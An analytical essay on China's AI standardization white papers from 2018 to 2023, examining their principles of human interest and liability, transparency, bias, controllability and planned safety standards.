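# China's AI Standardization White Papers: Human Interest, Liability and Controllability

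## The 2018 white paper: who wrote it and what it contains

In January 2018 the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, published a 98-page *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization*. CESI wrote it with a group of companies and universities to propose which technical standards China should draw up for artificial intelligence. Most of the text surveys technology and industry. In a few pages in the middle on safety, ethics and privacy, the white paper puts forward two principles: AI should ultimately serve the interests of humanity, and clear systems of responsibility should cover both its development and its use. The authority of those principles depends on how Chinese standards work and on the status of a white paper among them.

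### What a Chinese standard can require

A technical standard is a written specification that many parties follow so that their products work together or their test results mean the same thing. Chinese law defines standards broadly, as technical requirements that need to be uniform in agriculture, industry, services and social undertakings. The English text of the law is *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017), from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization. Four kinds of standards matter for AI.

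| Kind | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | The State Council, or a body it authorizes | Nobody may make, sell, import or supply a product or service that fails it |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The national standardization authority | Voluntary, though the state encourages adoption |
| Industry standard (for example SJ/T, in electronics) | The ministry in charge of the industry | Voluntary |
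| Group standard | An association, chamber of commerce or industry alliance | Members follow it by agreement, and outsiders may use it |

The law reserves mandatory standards for health, the safety of life and property, national security, the environment and basic economic and social management. Other standards are nominally voluntary, but a company must disclose which standards it follows, and it faces civil liability if its products fall short of a standard it has disclosed. A GB/T standard can therefore bind a firm that has announced it. Ding, Triolo and Sacks (2018), three analysts of Chinese technology policy, go further in *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*. They describe domestic standards as a form of regulation because companies can face audits against them even where the standards are not formally binding.

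Mandatory AI standards were scarce in 2018. Of the 200 published, unfinished and planned standards in the white paper's annex, only two carry the plain GB prefix, which marks a mandatory standard. One covers the safety of industrial robots, and the other covers industrial trucks, though its title excludes driverless ones. This has begun to change. In 2026, the Standardization Administration of China issued a plan for 29 mandatory standards, headed by basic safety requirements for applications of AI agents, in its *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知*.

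A white paper belongs to none of these categories. It can recommend writing a standard, and that standard may later have force, but the recommendation binds nobody. The law on standards dates from 1988. According to NPC Observer's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China*, the law's current text, a revision of November 2017, took effect on 1 January 2018. CESI published the white paper that month.

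### The institutions behind it

The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) oversees national standards. It is part of the State Administration for Market Regulation, a ministry-level agency, according to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the paper. Technical committees of experts and interested parties do much of the drafting. One of them, TC260, covers information security. By early 2018 it had begun work on security requirements for fingerprint, face and iris recognition, and it later produced separate white papers on AI security. Another committee, TC28, covers information technology in general.

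No committee was responsible for AI as a whole. In chapter 4 of the white paper, the drafters complain that each committee worked only within its own field and that nobody coordinated them. To address this, SAC approved a national AI standardization General Working Group and an accompanying expert advisory group in the same month as the paper. The General Working Group plans the standards system, coordinates the division of work among committees, runs trials and organizes China's part in international work. Its secretariat is at CESI. TC28 did not get an AI subcommittee until 6 August 2020. SESEC (2020) reported that more than 70 experts attended the subcommittee's first meeting in Beijing that day and 300 others joined online.

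CESI compiled the proposals and also ran the office of the group responsible for pursuing them. That is probably a better reason to take the paper seriously than its formal status. Seven years later, CESI still spoke for the national effort in its *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025).

The title page lists CESI as the "compiling unit" and SAC's Second Industrial Department as the "guidance unit". The preface adds that the industry ministry's Science and Technology Department also guided the preparatory research. English-language accounts have tended to blur these roles. CSET introduces the paper as "government-issued", and Ding and colleagues name SAC as the issuer. Both descriptions have some basis in SAC's guidance, but they make the paper sound more like state policy than it was.

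DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, puts the number of contributing organizations at "more than 30" in its introduction to the excerpts by Ding (2018), in *Translation*. But the Chinese original, CESI's *人工智能标准化白皮书* (2018), lists exactly 30, including CESI. Twenty-one are companies, including Huawei, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance, several specialists in face recognition, and the Chinese subsidiaries of IBM, Intel and Panasonic. Five are universities, including Tsinghua and Peking University, and the rest are public research institutes.

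### What the drafters wanted

The 2018 white paper says it is not a comprehensive review of AI and offers only a moderate amount of opinion. It describes itself as an initial link between technology, industry and standardization. The drafters planned to keep revising it, and CSET (2021) translated a new edition dated July 2021.

The stated aim of the 2018 white paper is to propose a system of AI standards. It argues that work on standards was in its infancy everywhere, so China stood "basically on the same starting line" as other countries and could take "the commanding heights of standards innovation" if it moved fast. It does not claim the same parity in the technology itself. Section 3.4, in Ding's translation, concedes a relatively large gap with developed countries in core algorithms, key equipment and high-end chips. Together, the two passages suggest that standards looked attractive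 because China could compete on them without first catching up in the technology.

The State Council, China's cabinet, had already called for a framework of AI standards in its 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set a goal of national leadership in a variety of AI fields by 2030. The framework was to be based on security, availability, interoperability and traceability. Ding and colleagues counted 24 uses of the Chinese word for "standards" in the plan, nearly as many as the 26 uses of the word for "policy". The white paper cites the plan as its mandate and tries to fill in the details of the framework.

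CESI also had a deadline to meet, the first meeting of a new international subcommittee for AI, due to take place in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018. Both the white paper and a call for American delegates, ANSI's *National Experts Sought for New Standards Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), give those dates. The joint information technology committee of the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, had created the subcommittee, SC 42, in October 2017. It did so at a plenary in Vladivostok, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2020). CESI had a finished proposal three months before the foreign delegations arrived. Its vice president, Sun Wenlong, led a large Chinese delegation and presented the paper at the meeting, according to Ding and colleagues. Another CESI official, Liu Yuli, became convener of a study group on computational approaches.

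People familiar with the process told Ding and colleagues that the choice of secretariat for SC 42 was hotly contested. The role went to ANSI, the American standards institute. Ding and colleagues regard the Beijing venue as a consolation of sorts for China, along with the choice of Wael Diab, a senior director at Huawei, as chair. The subcommittee's business plan lists Diab under the United States, although Huawei is a Chinese company.

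### Six chapters and a short section on safety

After the preface, chapter 2 covers the history and definition of AI. The white paper defines AI as the theories, methods, technologies and systems that use computers, or computer-controlled machines, to simulate and extend human intelligence, perceive an environment, acquire knowledge and use that knowledge to get the best result. It classes all AI systems existing at the time as "weak" AI, built for particular functions. It also reports a view from American experts that "strong" AI, with real thought and self-awareness, was at least several decades away, and this outlook shaped the pages on safety.

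Chapter 3 is the longest before the annexes. It covers machine learning, computer vision, speech and other technologies, then the industry and its markets, and turns to safety, ethics and privacy only in section 3.3. Chapter 4 reviews existing standards work in China and abroad, including seven projects at the engineering association IEEE on subjects such as transparency and algorithmic bias. The drafters therefore knew that others were already trying to turn ethics into standards. They list as one obstacle that ethical and safety standards often lag behind the technology. Chapter 5 sets out the proposed standards system, and chapter 6 gives the recommendations, the last of which is to improve standards, laws and policies on safety, ethics and privacy.

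Section 3.3 takes up about three and a half pages, from page 32 to page 35, while the ten company case studies at the back fill 28. All ten come from firms on the contributors' list. One of them fits poorly with the section on privacy, though CESI printed both without comment. In section 3.3 the drafters warn that government departments and individual officials might misuse personal data. In the case study, the Chongqing company Kaize describes a police face-recognition system at a shopping centre, with a watchlist of fugitives, drug users and people with records of theft, and counts the interception of several people on the list as a success.

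The heart of the paper, for its authors, is the standards system in chapter 5. It has six lettered parts:

- A, foundations: terms, reference architecture, data, and testing and evaluation.
- B, platforms and support: cloud computing, big data, chips, sensors and AI platforms.
- C, key technologies, such as machine learning, language processing, computer vision and biometrics.
- D, products and services, among them robots, vehicles and smart devices.
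- E, applications in particular sectors, such as manufacturing, transport, medicine and finance.
- F, safety and ethics, which also takes in privacy.

In the diagram, A is at the bottom and E is at the top. F runs vertically along the right side and spans the other five, so a standard for medical imaging or household robots could have its own safety or ethics component. The Chinese word translated here as "safety", 安全, covers protection from both accidents and attacks. CSET's translation uses "safety" in the heading of section 3.3 and "security" in the heading of part F.

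The scheme puts safety in a column beside everything else. The drafters plainly intend this to mean that safety matters everywhere, but it could also mean that no other part of the scheme has to deal with it. Their list of urgent work is less reassuring, because they file only one of its 31 standards under safety. The government's own scheme followed in 2020 and is available in English as CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

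### How readers abroad took it

The first English-language report, *China Aims to Get the Jump on AI Standardization* (2018), appeared within days on Synced, an AI news site. It focused on the race for standards and the company cases and mentioned ethics only in passing. The June 2018 article by Ding, Triolo and Sacks did more to shape how outsiders understood the white paper, partly because it was published with Ding's translation of the pages on safety, ethics and privacy and the section on why standards matter.

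Ding and colleagues saw the white paper and the Beijing meeting as China's first bid to lead in AI policy. They found the discussion of privacy "thoughtful and at times frank", and treated the ideas as proposals in a continuing debate among Chinese officials, companies and academics. In their account, China was motivated partly by the royalties and market share that standards could bring, and partly by the hope that standards could prevent conspicuous accidents and so avoid a public backlash. They linked both motives to a long-standing complaint that China had no say when others wrote the rules of the internet.

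Their main worry was who had drafted the white paper. Most of the drafters came from the private sector, and they included no counterpart to the major civil society groups that were leading similar discussions in the United States. They feared that if China gained influence over international standards, government-driven technical organizations would gain influence too and independent voices would lose it. The list of contributors supports their description of the drafters, since it includes no consumer body or advocacy group. The contrast with the United States is slightly overstated, though, because one of the article's examples of civil society is the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded.

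The article also contains two errors that later readers could easily repeat. It gives the number of urgent standards as 23, but the Chinese text has 31. It also lists four ethical principles, while the Chinese text has only two, human interest and liability. The other two on the article's list, transparency and the "consistency of rights and responsibilities", are parts of the liability principle. Transparency applies to the development of AI, and consistency applies to its use.

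## The principles of human interest and liability

The ethics section of the white paper, 3.3.2, takes up about a page. The drafters claim that AI extends human values as well as human intelligence, and that its development should therefore take proper account of those values. They add that ethical requirements for AI depend on deep thought and broad agreement among the public, and set out two "consensus principles". They cite no survey or consultation showing that the public agreed on either.

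### Human interest as the ultimate goal

Under the principle of human interest, the ultimate goal of AI should be to realize the interests of humanity. Ding's translation, "to benefit human welfare", is smoother but hides a link to an earlier passage. The Chinese text from CESI uses 利益, "interests", the same word it uses a few paragraphs earlier for the interests of "most humans".

The drafters say the principle reflects respect for human rights, the greatest benefit to people and the natural environment, and a reduction in technological risk and harm to society. These aims can conflict, because total benefit can rise while some people lose, and human rights usually limit what anyone may do to one person for the good of others. The drafters don't say which aim takes priority. The place of nature is also unclear. They want AI to maximize benefit to the environment but make human interests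 alone the ultimate goal, so the environment may matter for its own sake or only because people depend on it.

The practical duties that follow are modest. Policy and law should create a good social environment for the development of AI, educate individuals about its ethics and safety, and alert society to misuse. People should also watch for AI decisions that depart from ethics. The principle therefore sets a goal for AI but assigns the duties to lawmakers, educators and the public. That is reasonable if AI is only a tool, and the White Paper classes every existing system as "weak" AI without a mind of its own. However, the passage doesn't require companies to do anything, so any duties for them have to come from the liability principle.

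### Whose interests count

Chapter 2's list of the characteristics of AI contains a stronger promise that AI systems must put people first. Ideally, they must serve people and should not harm them, least of all on purpose.

Read strictly, the "no harm" passage would rule out a great deal, including self-driving cars, which will sometimes injure people even if they are safer than human drivers. Section 3.3 begins with a looser test, under which the public must trust that the safety benefits of AI far outweigh the harm. The white paper's table of AI products also includes military and police robots without comment, though such robots need not carry weapons. The "no harm" passage is probably best read as an aspiration, since it is qualified by "ideally".

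Section 3.3.1, on safety, words the principle differently. The drafters reason that an AI system's results depend on its initial settings, so its design goals must agree with the interests and ethics of "most humans" for it to make relatively safe decisions even when circumstances change. The qualifier "most" is important to the principle of human interest.

A majority test guards against a system that serves only its owner, but it does not protect a minority whose interests differ from everyone else's, the group that human rights are supposed to protect. The white paper's own example supports a test based on rights, because it treats sex discrimination in university admissions as wrong without considering how many people it hurts.

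A charitable reading reconciles the passages. Designers aim at what most people want, because no design can satisfy everybody, but human rights set limits that no majority can override. The text never states this, however. It also doesn't specify whether "most humans" means most users, most citizens or most people alive, or who would find out what those people want. It notes that countries disagree and calls for China to help write universal rules, but it doesn't address disagreement within a country.

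Section 3.4 of the AI Standardization White Paper mentions a hard case, the "trolley problem" for self-driving cars, where every available action harms someone and the car must in effect choose whom. The paper says standards should put people first and make sure that intelligent systems obey and serve human ethics. This gives the car's designer little help, because the choice is between harming one person and harming another.

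### Who answers for what

Under the liability principle, the drafters want a clear system of responsibility for both the development and the application of the technology, and they attach a further principle to each.

| | Development | Application |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Hold developers or departments to account | Create a reasonable system of liability and compensation |
| Further principle | Transparency | Consistency of rights and responsibilities |
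| Duties | Know how and why a system decides; know where its data came from; watch for harm from AI systems working together | Record necessary business data; supervise algorithms; subject commercial uses to reasonable review |
| Protection for companies | None stated | Reasonable use of intellectual property and trade secrets to protect core parameters |

The Chinese word 责任 covers both legal liability and broader responsibility, and the liability principle seems to require both meanings. Compensation suggests a court or an insurer, while holding a developer to account could mean something as mild as a reprimand from a manager.

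Ding translates the same Chinese term for the principle for application in two ways, first as "equal rights and responsibility" and then as "consistency of rights and responsibilities", which can make it look like two ideas to English readers. Under this principle, a company may protect its valuable secrets, and in return it keeps records and accepts oversight.

The table shows who should answer for development, although "departments" is vague and probably means units inside an organization. It does not show who pays when an application harms someone. Section 3.3.1 lists more parties, namely technology developers, product manufacturers or service providers, and end users. It calls for rules that set specific rights and obligations for each of them and take account of fault. Because the list includes end users, the person operating a system could share the blame.

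Chapter 2 of CESI's AI Standardization White Paper describes another set of roles in an AI system: infrastructure provider, information provider, information processor and "system coordinator". The coordinator sets the overall requirements, including legal ones, and monitors and audits the system to check that it meets them. The white paper states that safety, privacy and ethics affect all four roles, but it never connects the roles to the liability principle, which would have been an obvious way to decide who is responsible for what.

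### Why blame depends on explanation

Under the transparency principle, people should know how and why an AI system made a specific decision. The drafters call this crucial for assigning liability but do not explain why. The likely reason is that a harmful decision might come from poor data, a design mistake, or a user who gave the system a job it was not built for. Different people control each of these, so nobody can show who was at fault until the cause is found. The drafters also expect that understanding how a system works will help people predict what it will do later, which could prevent some of the harm.

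The leading technology of the time, however, did not offer such explanations. The white paper gives neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting large numbers of internal values, as its example of where people need to know why a particular output appeared. But chapter 3 says that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, gives up explainability and pursues only effectiveness, while traditional machine learning balances the two. Chapter 4 adds that users and developers alike generally see AI systems as a "black box".

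Taken literally, the transparency principle would therefore count against much of the technology that the white paper promotes. The drafters do not say whether a developer should avoid deep learning for important decisions, accept a partial explanation, or wait for better methods. Chapter 4 proposes to address the black box problem with a technical framework that defines what each component of a system does. This could help an engineer find a faulty part, but it would not explain why the system turned down a particular person.

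Liability also depends less on explanation than the drafters suggest. The link holds where the law assigns liability by fault, but a law can also make a party pay regardless of fault, as many legal systems do for defective products. A victim could then receive compensation even if nobody ever understood the decision, though the party that paid might still need an explanation to recover some of the money from a supplier. The drafters' phrase "reasonable system of liability and compensation" allows either approach. Unfortunately, they did not discuss the choice, which determines how much depends on solving the black box problem.

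### The university admissions example

The white paper gives one worked example of an ethical failure, under the principle of human interest. A university uses machine learning to assess applications. The past admissions data used for training reflect a bias, such as discrimination by sex, whether or not anyone intended it. The algorithm may then worsen the bias in a vicious circle of repeated calculation. If nobody corrects it, the bias could become permanent in society.

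The white paper does not explain how a model could make a bias worse instead of just copying it. As an illustration with numbers that are not from the white paper, suppose that past reviewers admitted 50 of every 100 qualified men and 40 of every 100 equally qualified women. A model trained to predict those decisions will score a man slightly above a woman with the same record. If the university then fills its places from the top of the ranking, men win every close case, and the university admits a smaller share of women than it did under the reviewers. If it uses the new decisions as training data for the following year, the model learns from an even more biased record.

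Under the principle of human interest, this biased decision is plainly wrong because it violates the applicants' rights. It is also the kind of decision that the white papers want people to watch for. But the principle does not make anyone responsible for finding or correcting the bias.

The liability principle can also be applied to this case, though the drafters do not do so themselves. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a software company built the model and the university runs it. The company's developers would have to know where the data came from and why the model scored an applicant as it did. They would have to check more than the source, because the drafters warn that even a dataset that seems to have no problems can hide prejudice. For example, if the company deleted the column for sex, the model might still infer it from the name of a girls' school.

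On the application side, the "necessary business data" might include each submitted application, the version of the model, the score and the final decision. Supervising the algorithm could mean changing only the applicant's sex and checking whether the score changes. This test can reveal discrimination without an explanation of how the network works. Records and testing can therefore serve some of the purposes that the white paper assigns to transparency.

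The company could still keep its "core parameters" secret. The white paper does not define this term, which could mean the values inside the trained model or, more loosely, whatever gives the company its advantage. A rejected applicant would gain little from seeing millions of numbers, but an inspector might need access to the model to test it. An obvious compromise would be to let an inspector examine the system in confidence, but the white paper does not propose this or say who should inspect it.

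The records would also contain personal information about every applicant, and in section 3.3.3 the drafters argue that consent alone is not enough to justify collecting and using such data. Somebody would have to decide how long the university may keep the records that prove it was fair. The drafters also write the duties on application almost entirely for business, referring to business data, commercial applications and commercial entities, but a public university is not a business. They do complain that neither business nor government has fully put the principle into practice, which suggests that they meant it to apply more widely, but the wording leaves it unclear whether the duties cover their own example.

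The white paper offers no way to decide whether the university or the company should compensate the applicant who lost her place, or how to divide the cost if both were careless.

### Secrets, combined systems and shared fault

The AI Standardization White Paper says that AI companies had not balanced the protection of trade secrets with transparency. It also blames engineers and design teams for tending to ignore ethics during development, and an industry not yet used to weighing the needs of everyone affected. This admission is notable because most of the contributing organizations were companies. But the paper only describes the imbalance. It calls for both "reasonable" review of commercial applications and "reasonable" protection of secrets, so a company and a regulator could each cite the same sentence against the other.

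The white paper has only one sentence on harm from several AI systems acting together, which asks developers to pay attention to it. To extend the admissions example, suppose the university feeds its model essay grades from one company's software and predicted exam results from another's. Each product might pass a test on its own while the combination shuts out applicants from poor schools. The white paper treats this as a development problem, but the developer of an essay grader may not know what the university will connect it to, and the university is better placed to know. The "system coordinator" in chapter 2 would be a natural party to hold responsible, but the white paper doesn't link that role to this problem.

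The white papers offer no rule for dividing fault. They do not specify who has to prove what, whether a victim can claim the full amount from any one of the parties, or whether a developer's responsibility ends once a customer alters the system. Later Chinese documents also address responsibility. For example, the governance principles issued by a national expert committee in June 2019 include "shared responsibility" as one of eight.

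The best reply to these objections is that the white paper was never meant to settle the matter. An institute that plans standards cannot create a right to compensation. The white paper says that "future policies and laws" should set out the duties on records, supervision and review. On this reading, the two principles are instructions to later lawmakers, and it would be unfair to judge them as a statute.

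That is a good answer on compensation and the division of fault. It is weaker on matters that standards normally settle, which are CESI's own field, such as what a system should log, how a developer should document the source of data, and how to test for bias. CESI says an evaluation of AI products should cover function, performance, safety, compatibility and interoperability. It does not list bias, even though its only worked ethical example is about bias and it knew that IEEE had already started a standard on the subject.

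### Comparison with the Asilomar principles

A year before the white paper, participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles*. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the list, surveyed the attendees and kept only principles that at least 90% of them supported. The survey did not cover the general public, but it did measure consensus among the attendees, whereas the white paper has no measured consensus behind it.

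The Asilomar list is broader about whose interests count. AI should benefit "as many people as possible", its economic gains should benefit all of humanity, and superintelligence should serve all humanity "rather than one state or organization". The list has no counterpart to "most humans". It also requires AI systems to respect the ideals of dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity in both design and operation. Its duty to match human values applies throughout a system's operation, while the white paper concentrates on the goals set at the start. The list doesn't settle what to do when people's values conflict, so it is hardly more useful than the white paper on that point.

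The white paper is more practical about liability than the Asilomar principles. The Asilomar principle on responsibility makes designers and builders "stakeholders in the moral implications" of their systems, responsible for shaping them. It does not mention compensation, records or review. The Asilomar principles discuss law mainly as a research question about how to update legal systems to manage the risks of AI.

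This emphasis on liability was somewhat unusual. In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) compared 27 sets of principles and found that governments mentioned accountability significantly less often than academic and non-profit bodies did, though only four of the documents came from governments. The 27 do not include the white paper, to which the researchers' own institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, contributed. The researchers left out technically detailed documents, including technical standards, and looked for principles listed item by item.

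Zeng and colleagues also point out that people may want "transparency" for different purposes, such as checking that a decision was fair or making a system safer and easier to trace and control. They credit the Asilomar list with separating these purposes. One of its principles requires that people be able to find out why an AI system caused harm, and another requires a satisfactory explanation when an autonomous system takes part in a judicial decision. The white paper puts prediction, blame and hidden prejudice under a single heading, which makes it hard to tell how much explanation would be enough.

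Their version is broader, since it applies to any specific decision and not only to harm and the courts. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, had criticized the two Asilomar principles as "much too narrow". He argued that everyone should know the purpose and means of all advanced AI systems, because many of their actions would be too complex and subtle for people to notice. The white paper would meet only part of his demand. Its drafters say that "human beings" should know how and why AI decides, but they do not specify which ones, and they let companies keep their core parameters secret.

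## Safety and controllability in the white papers, 2018 to 2023

The 2018 white paper has no principle of controllability and never defines what it would mean for people to control an AI system. Section 3.3.1 does argue that AI is unusually hard to control. The word "controllable" also appears in chapter 6 and in later white papers from CESI and from TC260, the information security committee, but it doesn't always mean the same thing.

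### Why the drafters turned to ethics

The argument in section 3.3.1 of CESI's 2018 text has five steps:

1. An AI system runs without human intervention and corrects itself. Once somebody has switched it on, it needs no further instructions to make decisions, and some of those decisions may have results that nobody expected.
2. The designers and manufacturers may not be able to predict the risks of their own product.
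3. Nuclear technology needs large facilities, but AI needs only computers and the internet. People with the right skills can make AI products anywhere and at any time, without expensive infrastructure.
4. Outsiders cannot openly trace how an AI program runs, and it is hard to control exactly how, or how fast, it spreads.
5. Regulators therefore cannot use the traditional methods of control. They have to consider deeper ethical questions and make sure that AI meets ethical requirements, because only this will really protect the public.

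The first two steps are sound, and they don't require an AI with a mind of its own. A program that sorts loan applications can surprise the people who wrote it. The argument about safety therefore doesn't depend on the 2018 white paper's view that "strong" AI was remote. The paper reports that most brain scientists expected to need centuries or even millennia to understand how the brain produces intelligence, if anyone ever did. Copying the brain's structure in hardware seemed more achievable, and engineers might manage it within decades.

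The third step describes the spread of AI better than its creation. Copying a finished program is cheap, but according to the white paper's own survey of chips, training a deep neural network takes an enormous amount of computing, mainly on clusters of specialized chips. Such clusters are expensive, and a regulator could find them.

The last step, which relies on ethics to solve the enforcement problem, does not follow. The third and fourth steps describe people and programs that a regulator cannot find, and a regulator who cannot find a program cannot check whether it meets an ethical requirement either. Somebody who writes fraud software at home is also unlikely to read the requirement.

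Ethical design could still help where developers mean well but cannot foresee everything. If a developer builds good goals into a system, every copy has them wherever it is used. This is probably why the AI Standardization White Paper calls for design goals that match the interests of most humans.

However, good goals are not enough to keep a system safe in new conditions. CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* describes two weaknesses of AI algorithms. A model's performance drops significantly when conditions are very different from its training, and changes too small for a person to see or hear can make it give the wrong output. A self-driving car could misread a road sign for either reason. Its designers would need better testing to catch this, and a better statement of values would not help much.

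In the same section, the white paper calls for legal duties as well as ethics. It also calls for universal international rules, since the people involved in one AI technology may come from countries that have signed no common agreement. Laws and treaties are themselves traditional controls. The premises support a more modest conclusion, that the existing controls are insufficient and ethics should supplement them.

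### Three meanings of control

The 2018 white paper touches on at least three kinds of control, and success at one says little about the others.

The most familiar sense of controllability is a person's control over a running system. The first step of the argument raises this problem, since the operator no longer gives instructions. Yet section 3.3.1 does not call for anyone to be able to override a decision or switch the system off. The closest equivalent is the "management" function in chapter 2, which monitors the system's resources and responds to faults. The chapter describes it as ordinary IT administration, such as deploying software and dealing with performance problems.

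The third and fourth steps concern a second kind of control, a government's control over the spread of a technology. In DigiChina's English translation, regulators lack "traditional control technology", which can misleadingly suggest a missing piece of engineering. The Chinese word, 管制, means control by an authority, as in traffic control or price control.

The third appears in chapter 6, where the second recommendation calls for research on core technologies with "secure and controllable" AI (安全可控) as the aim. In Chinese technology policy, this phrase can also mean less dependence on foreign suppliers. The paper doesn't define it, but the recommendation is about breaking through bottlenecks in theory and key technologies, and it mentions no safeguards. The paper also acknowledges that China was well behind in chips and core algorithms. The phrase may refer to safety here, but reducing dependence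 on foreign suppliers fits the passage at least as well.

When a Chinese document calls for controllable AI, the reader has to ask who is supposed to control what. The term could refer to a country's control over its technology supply or to people's ability to stop a system that goes wrong. A country could make all its chips and software at home and still have no way to stop a malfunctioning trading program, while an imported program could have an excellent off switch.

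In a passage on data in the 2021 edition, CESI asks for measures to ensure the "safe, reliable, and controllable development" of data security and AI, so that criminals cannot abuse them. Here, control means preventing the misuse of data, rather than controlling a running system or a supply chain.

### What CESI planned to standardize

The 2018 white paper describes safety as a precondition for AI, so one would expect its plans to include safety. Chapter 5 lists 31 standards that China urgently needed, all of them still at the planning stage.

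| Category | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 3 | Terms, reference architecture, grading and evaluation |
| Platforms and support | 6 | AI platforms, edge computing, chips |
| Key technologies | 17 | Machine learning, computer vision, voice interaction, virtual and augmented reality |
| Products | 1 | Customer service robots |
| Applications and services | 3 | Smart homes, medical imaging |
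| Security | 1 | Security situational awareness |

The list has no ethics category. Its one security standard concerns "situational awareness", which in cybersecurity means combining signs of attack from across a network into an overall picture. It is unclear from the title whether the standard would protect AI systems or use AI to protect something else. One other relevant item, a safety test for virtual reality headsets, is listed under virtual reality. By comparison, eight of the 31 standards cover voice interaction, including one for smart speakers.

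The longer list in the annex is similar. CESI classes ten of its 200 standards as security. Six cover the Internet of Things, two cover cloud computing, one covers biometric login, and one is the same standard on situational awareness. They mostly deal with protecting networks and data from attackers, and hardly address accidents caused by AI systems.

The white paper acknowledges in section 5.2.6 that few standards address the safety of AI itself, and it calls for work on a reference architecture for AI safety, on risks, on ethical design and on safety evaluation. None of these is on the urgent list, which puts smart speakers first. That list is hard to reconcile with section 4.5, which argues that where AI systems directly affect human life, standards should regulate and evaluate them before they come into wide use.

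Chapter 6 partly explains this by proposing to start with the most urgently needed standards and the most mature subjects. This is a sensible way to run a standards programme, but it means that safety standards will arrive late, which is the problem described in chapter 4. Companies already knew how to score a speech recognizer, while there was no agreed test for ethical design.

### The 2021 edition and its risk model

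The 2021 edition had almost twice as many contributing organizations as the first but contains less about ethics. Its main text does not restate the two principles. Its short passage on "AI ethics challenges" makes only two points: people are slow to recognize the moral hazards of AI products, and the products lack robust ethical controls even as they gain more autonomy in making decisions. The second point is arguably a better statement of the control problem than anything in the 2018 edition, but CESI does not develop it. None of its five recommendations is devoted to safety or ethics, whereas the fifth recommendation in the 2018 edition was.

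Safety and ethics remain part of the standards system, which by then followed the government's 2020 guidelines. They form category H, the last of eight, with subdivisions for security and privacy protection, ethics, and other matters. CESI describes the category mainly in terms of information security, along with ethical standards "involving traditional morality and legal order". Across all eight categories, CESI counts 215 standards that Chinese bodies had issued, approved, begun to study or planned.

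The most useful part of the edition for this subject is a planned standard on risk assessment. It would set levels, requirements and a method for judging which level an AI product reaches. CESI expected developers, users and outside assessors to apply it. The model divides AI risk into three classes:

- **Technology risk** covers data, algorithms and systems. The items to assess include accuracy, robustness, bias and transparency.
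- **Management risk** covers the organization behind the product. An assessor would look at its structure, its handling of ethical risk, its staff training, its accountability, and its independent monitoring and auditing.
- **Application risk** covers the effects on people, including fairness, privacy and the right to know.

Controllability is also among the items to assess. A hospital might use the model when buying software for reading scans (my example, not CESI's). An assessor could test the software's accuracy on patients unlike those in its training data, check who at the supplier must answer for errors, and ask whether patients know that software has read their scans. A product could do well on the first test and badly on the other two.

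This improves on the 2018 edition because an outsider can check accountability and transparency, which that edition presented as parts of the liability principle, and bias, which was missing from its list of what to evaluate. But the description doesn't explain how an assessor should measure controllability, or how controllable a product must be before anyone may sell it. A hospital could learn that one product is riskier than another, but not whether either is safe enough.

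### The 2019 AI security white paper

The other two white papers come from a working group on big data security within TC260. Both list CESI first among their institutional authors, so their views are hardly independent of CESI's.

The first, TC260's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)*, had 29 institutional authors, including several cybersecurity companies. It opens with an instruction from China's leader, Xi Jinping, to the Politburo to "ensure the security, reliability, and control of artificial intelligence". Control here is a national aim, alongside protecting the people's interests and national security, rather than a technical requirement for engineers.

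The working group covers new kinds of attack, the abuse of AI, and hidden dangers in algorithms, data, infrastructure and applications. It says its main subject is the security of AI itself, and the English translator judged that "security" suited most of the text better than "safety". But the group uses the term broadly, and includes ethics and privacy in its description of AI security standards.

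The group's survey of work abroad introduces a more technical idea of controllability. It describes a draft report from the international subcommittee SC 42 that treats controllability, transparency, verifiability and explicability as ways to make AI trustworthy. It also describes an IEEE project on fail-safe design for autonomous systems that keep operating after a malfunction and could harm people. That project comes closer to the problem of stopping a running system than anything in the 2018 white paper.

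On existing Chinese standards, the group is blunt. TC260 had worked on biometrics, smart homes, data security and personal information, but China had no officially established security standards for AI itself. That was almost two years after CESI had said much the same. The group proposed a system in six parts:

- fundamentals
- data, algorithms and models
- technologies and systems
- management and services
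- testing and evaluation
- products and applications

None of the six is named for ethics, despite the group's broad description of its subject.

### What changed with generative AI

Yao, Shangguan and colleagues (2023) wrote the second edition, *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）*, for the same TC260 working group. It came out in May 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT. Their 20 institutions include a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. They report that models with tens of billions of parameters had shown near-human abilities, which led people to believe that general AI might be on its way. The 2018 white paper had been confident that it was decades away.

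They name six risks:

- Companies train models on what users type in, so personal information and trade secrets may leak.
- Models have become so complex that explaining them is even harder than before.
- Unreliable behaviour still holds AI back in critical uses such as self-driving cars and fully automated surgery.
- People misuse AI, for example to commit fraud with fake video.
- Models and training data have become valuable enough to steal.
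- Models may carry political and moral views that threaten China's "online ideological security".

Yao and colleagues define AI security by the usual aims of cybersecurity (confidentiality, integrity, availability and resistance to attack) plus reliability, transparency, explainability, fairness and privacy. Of these, reliability is the closest to safety from accidents, since it means that a system keeps working towards its set goals despite noise, interference or unexpected changes.

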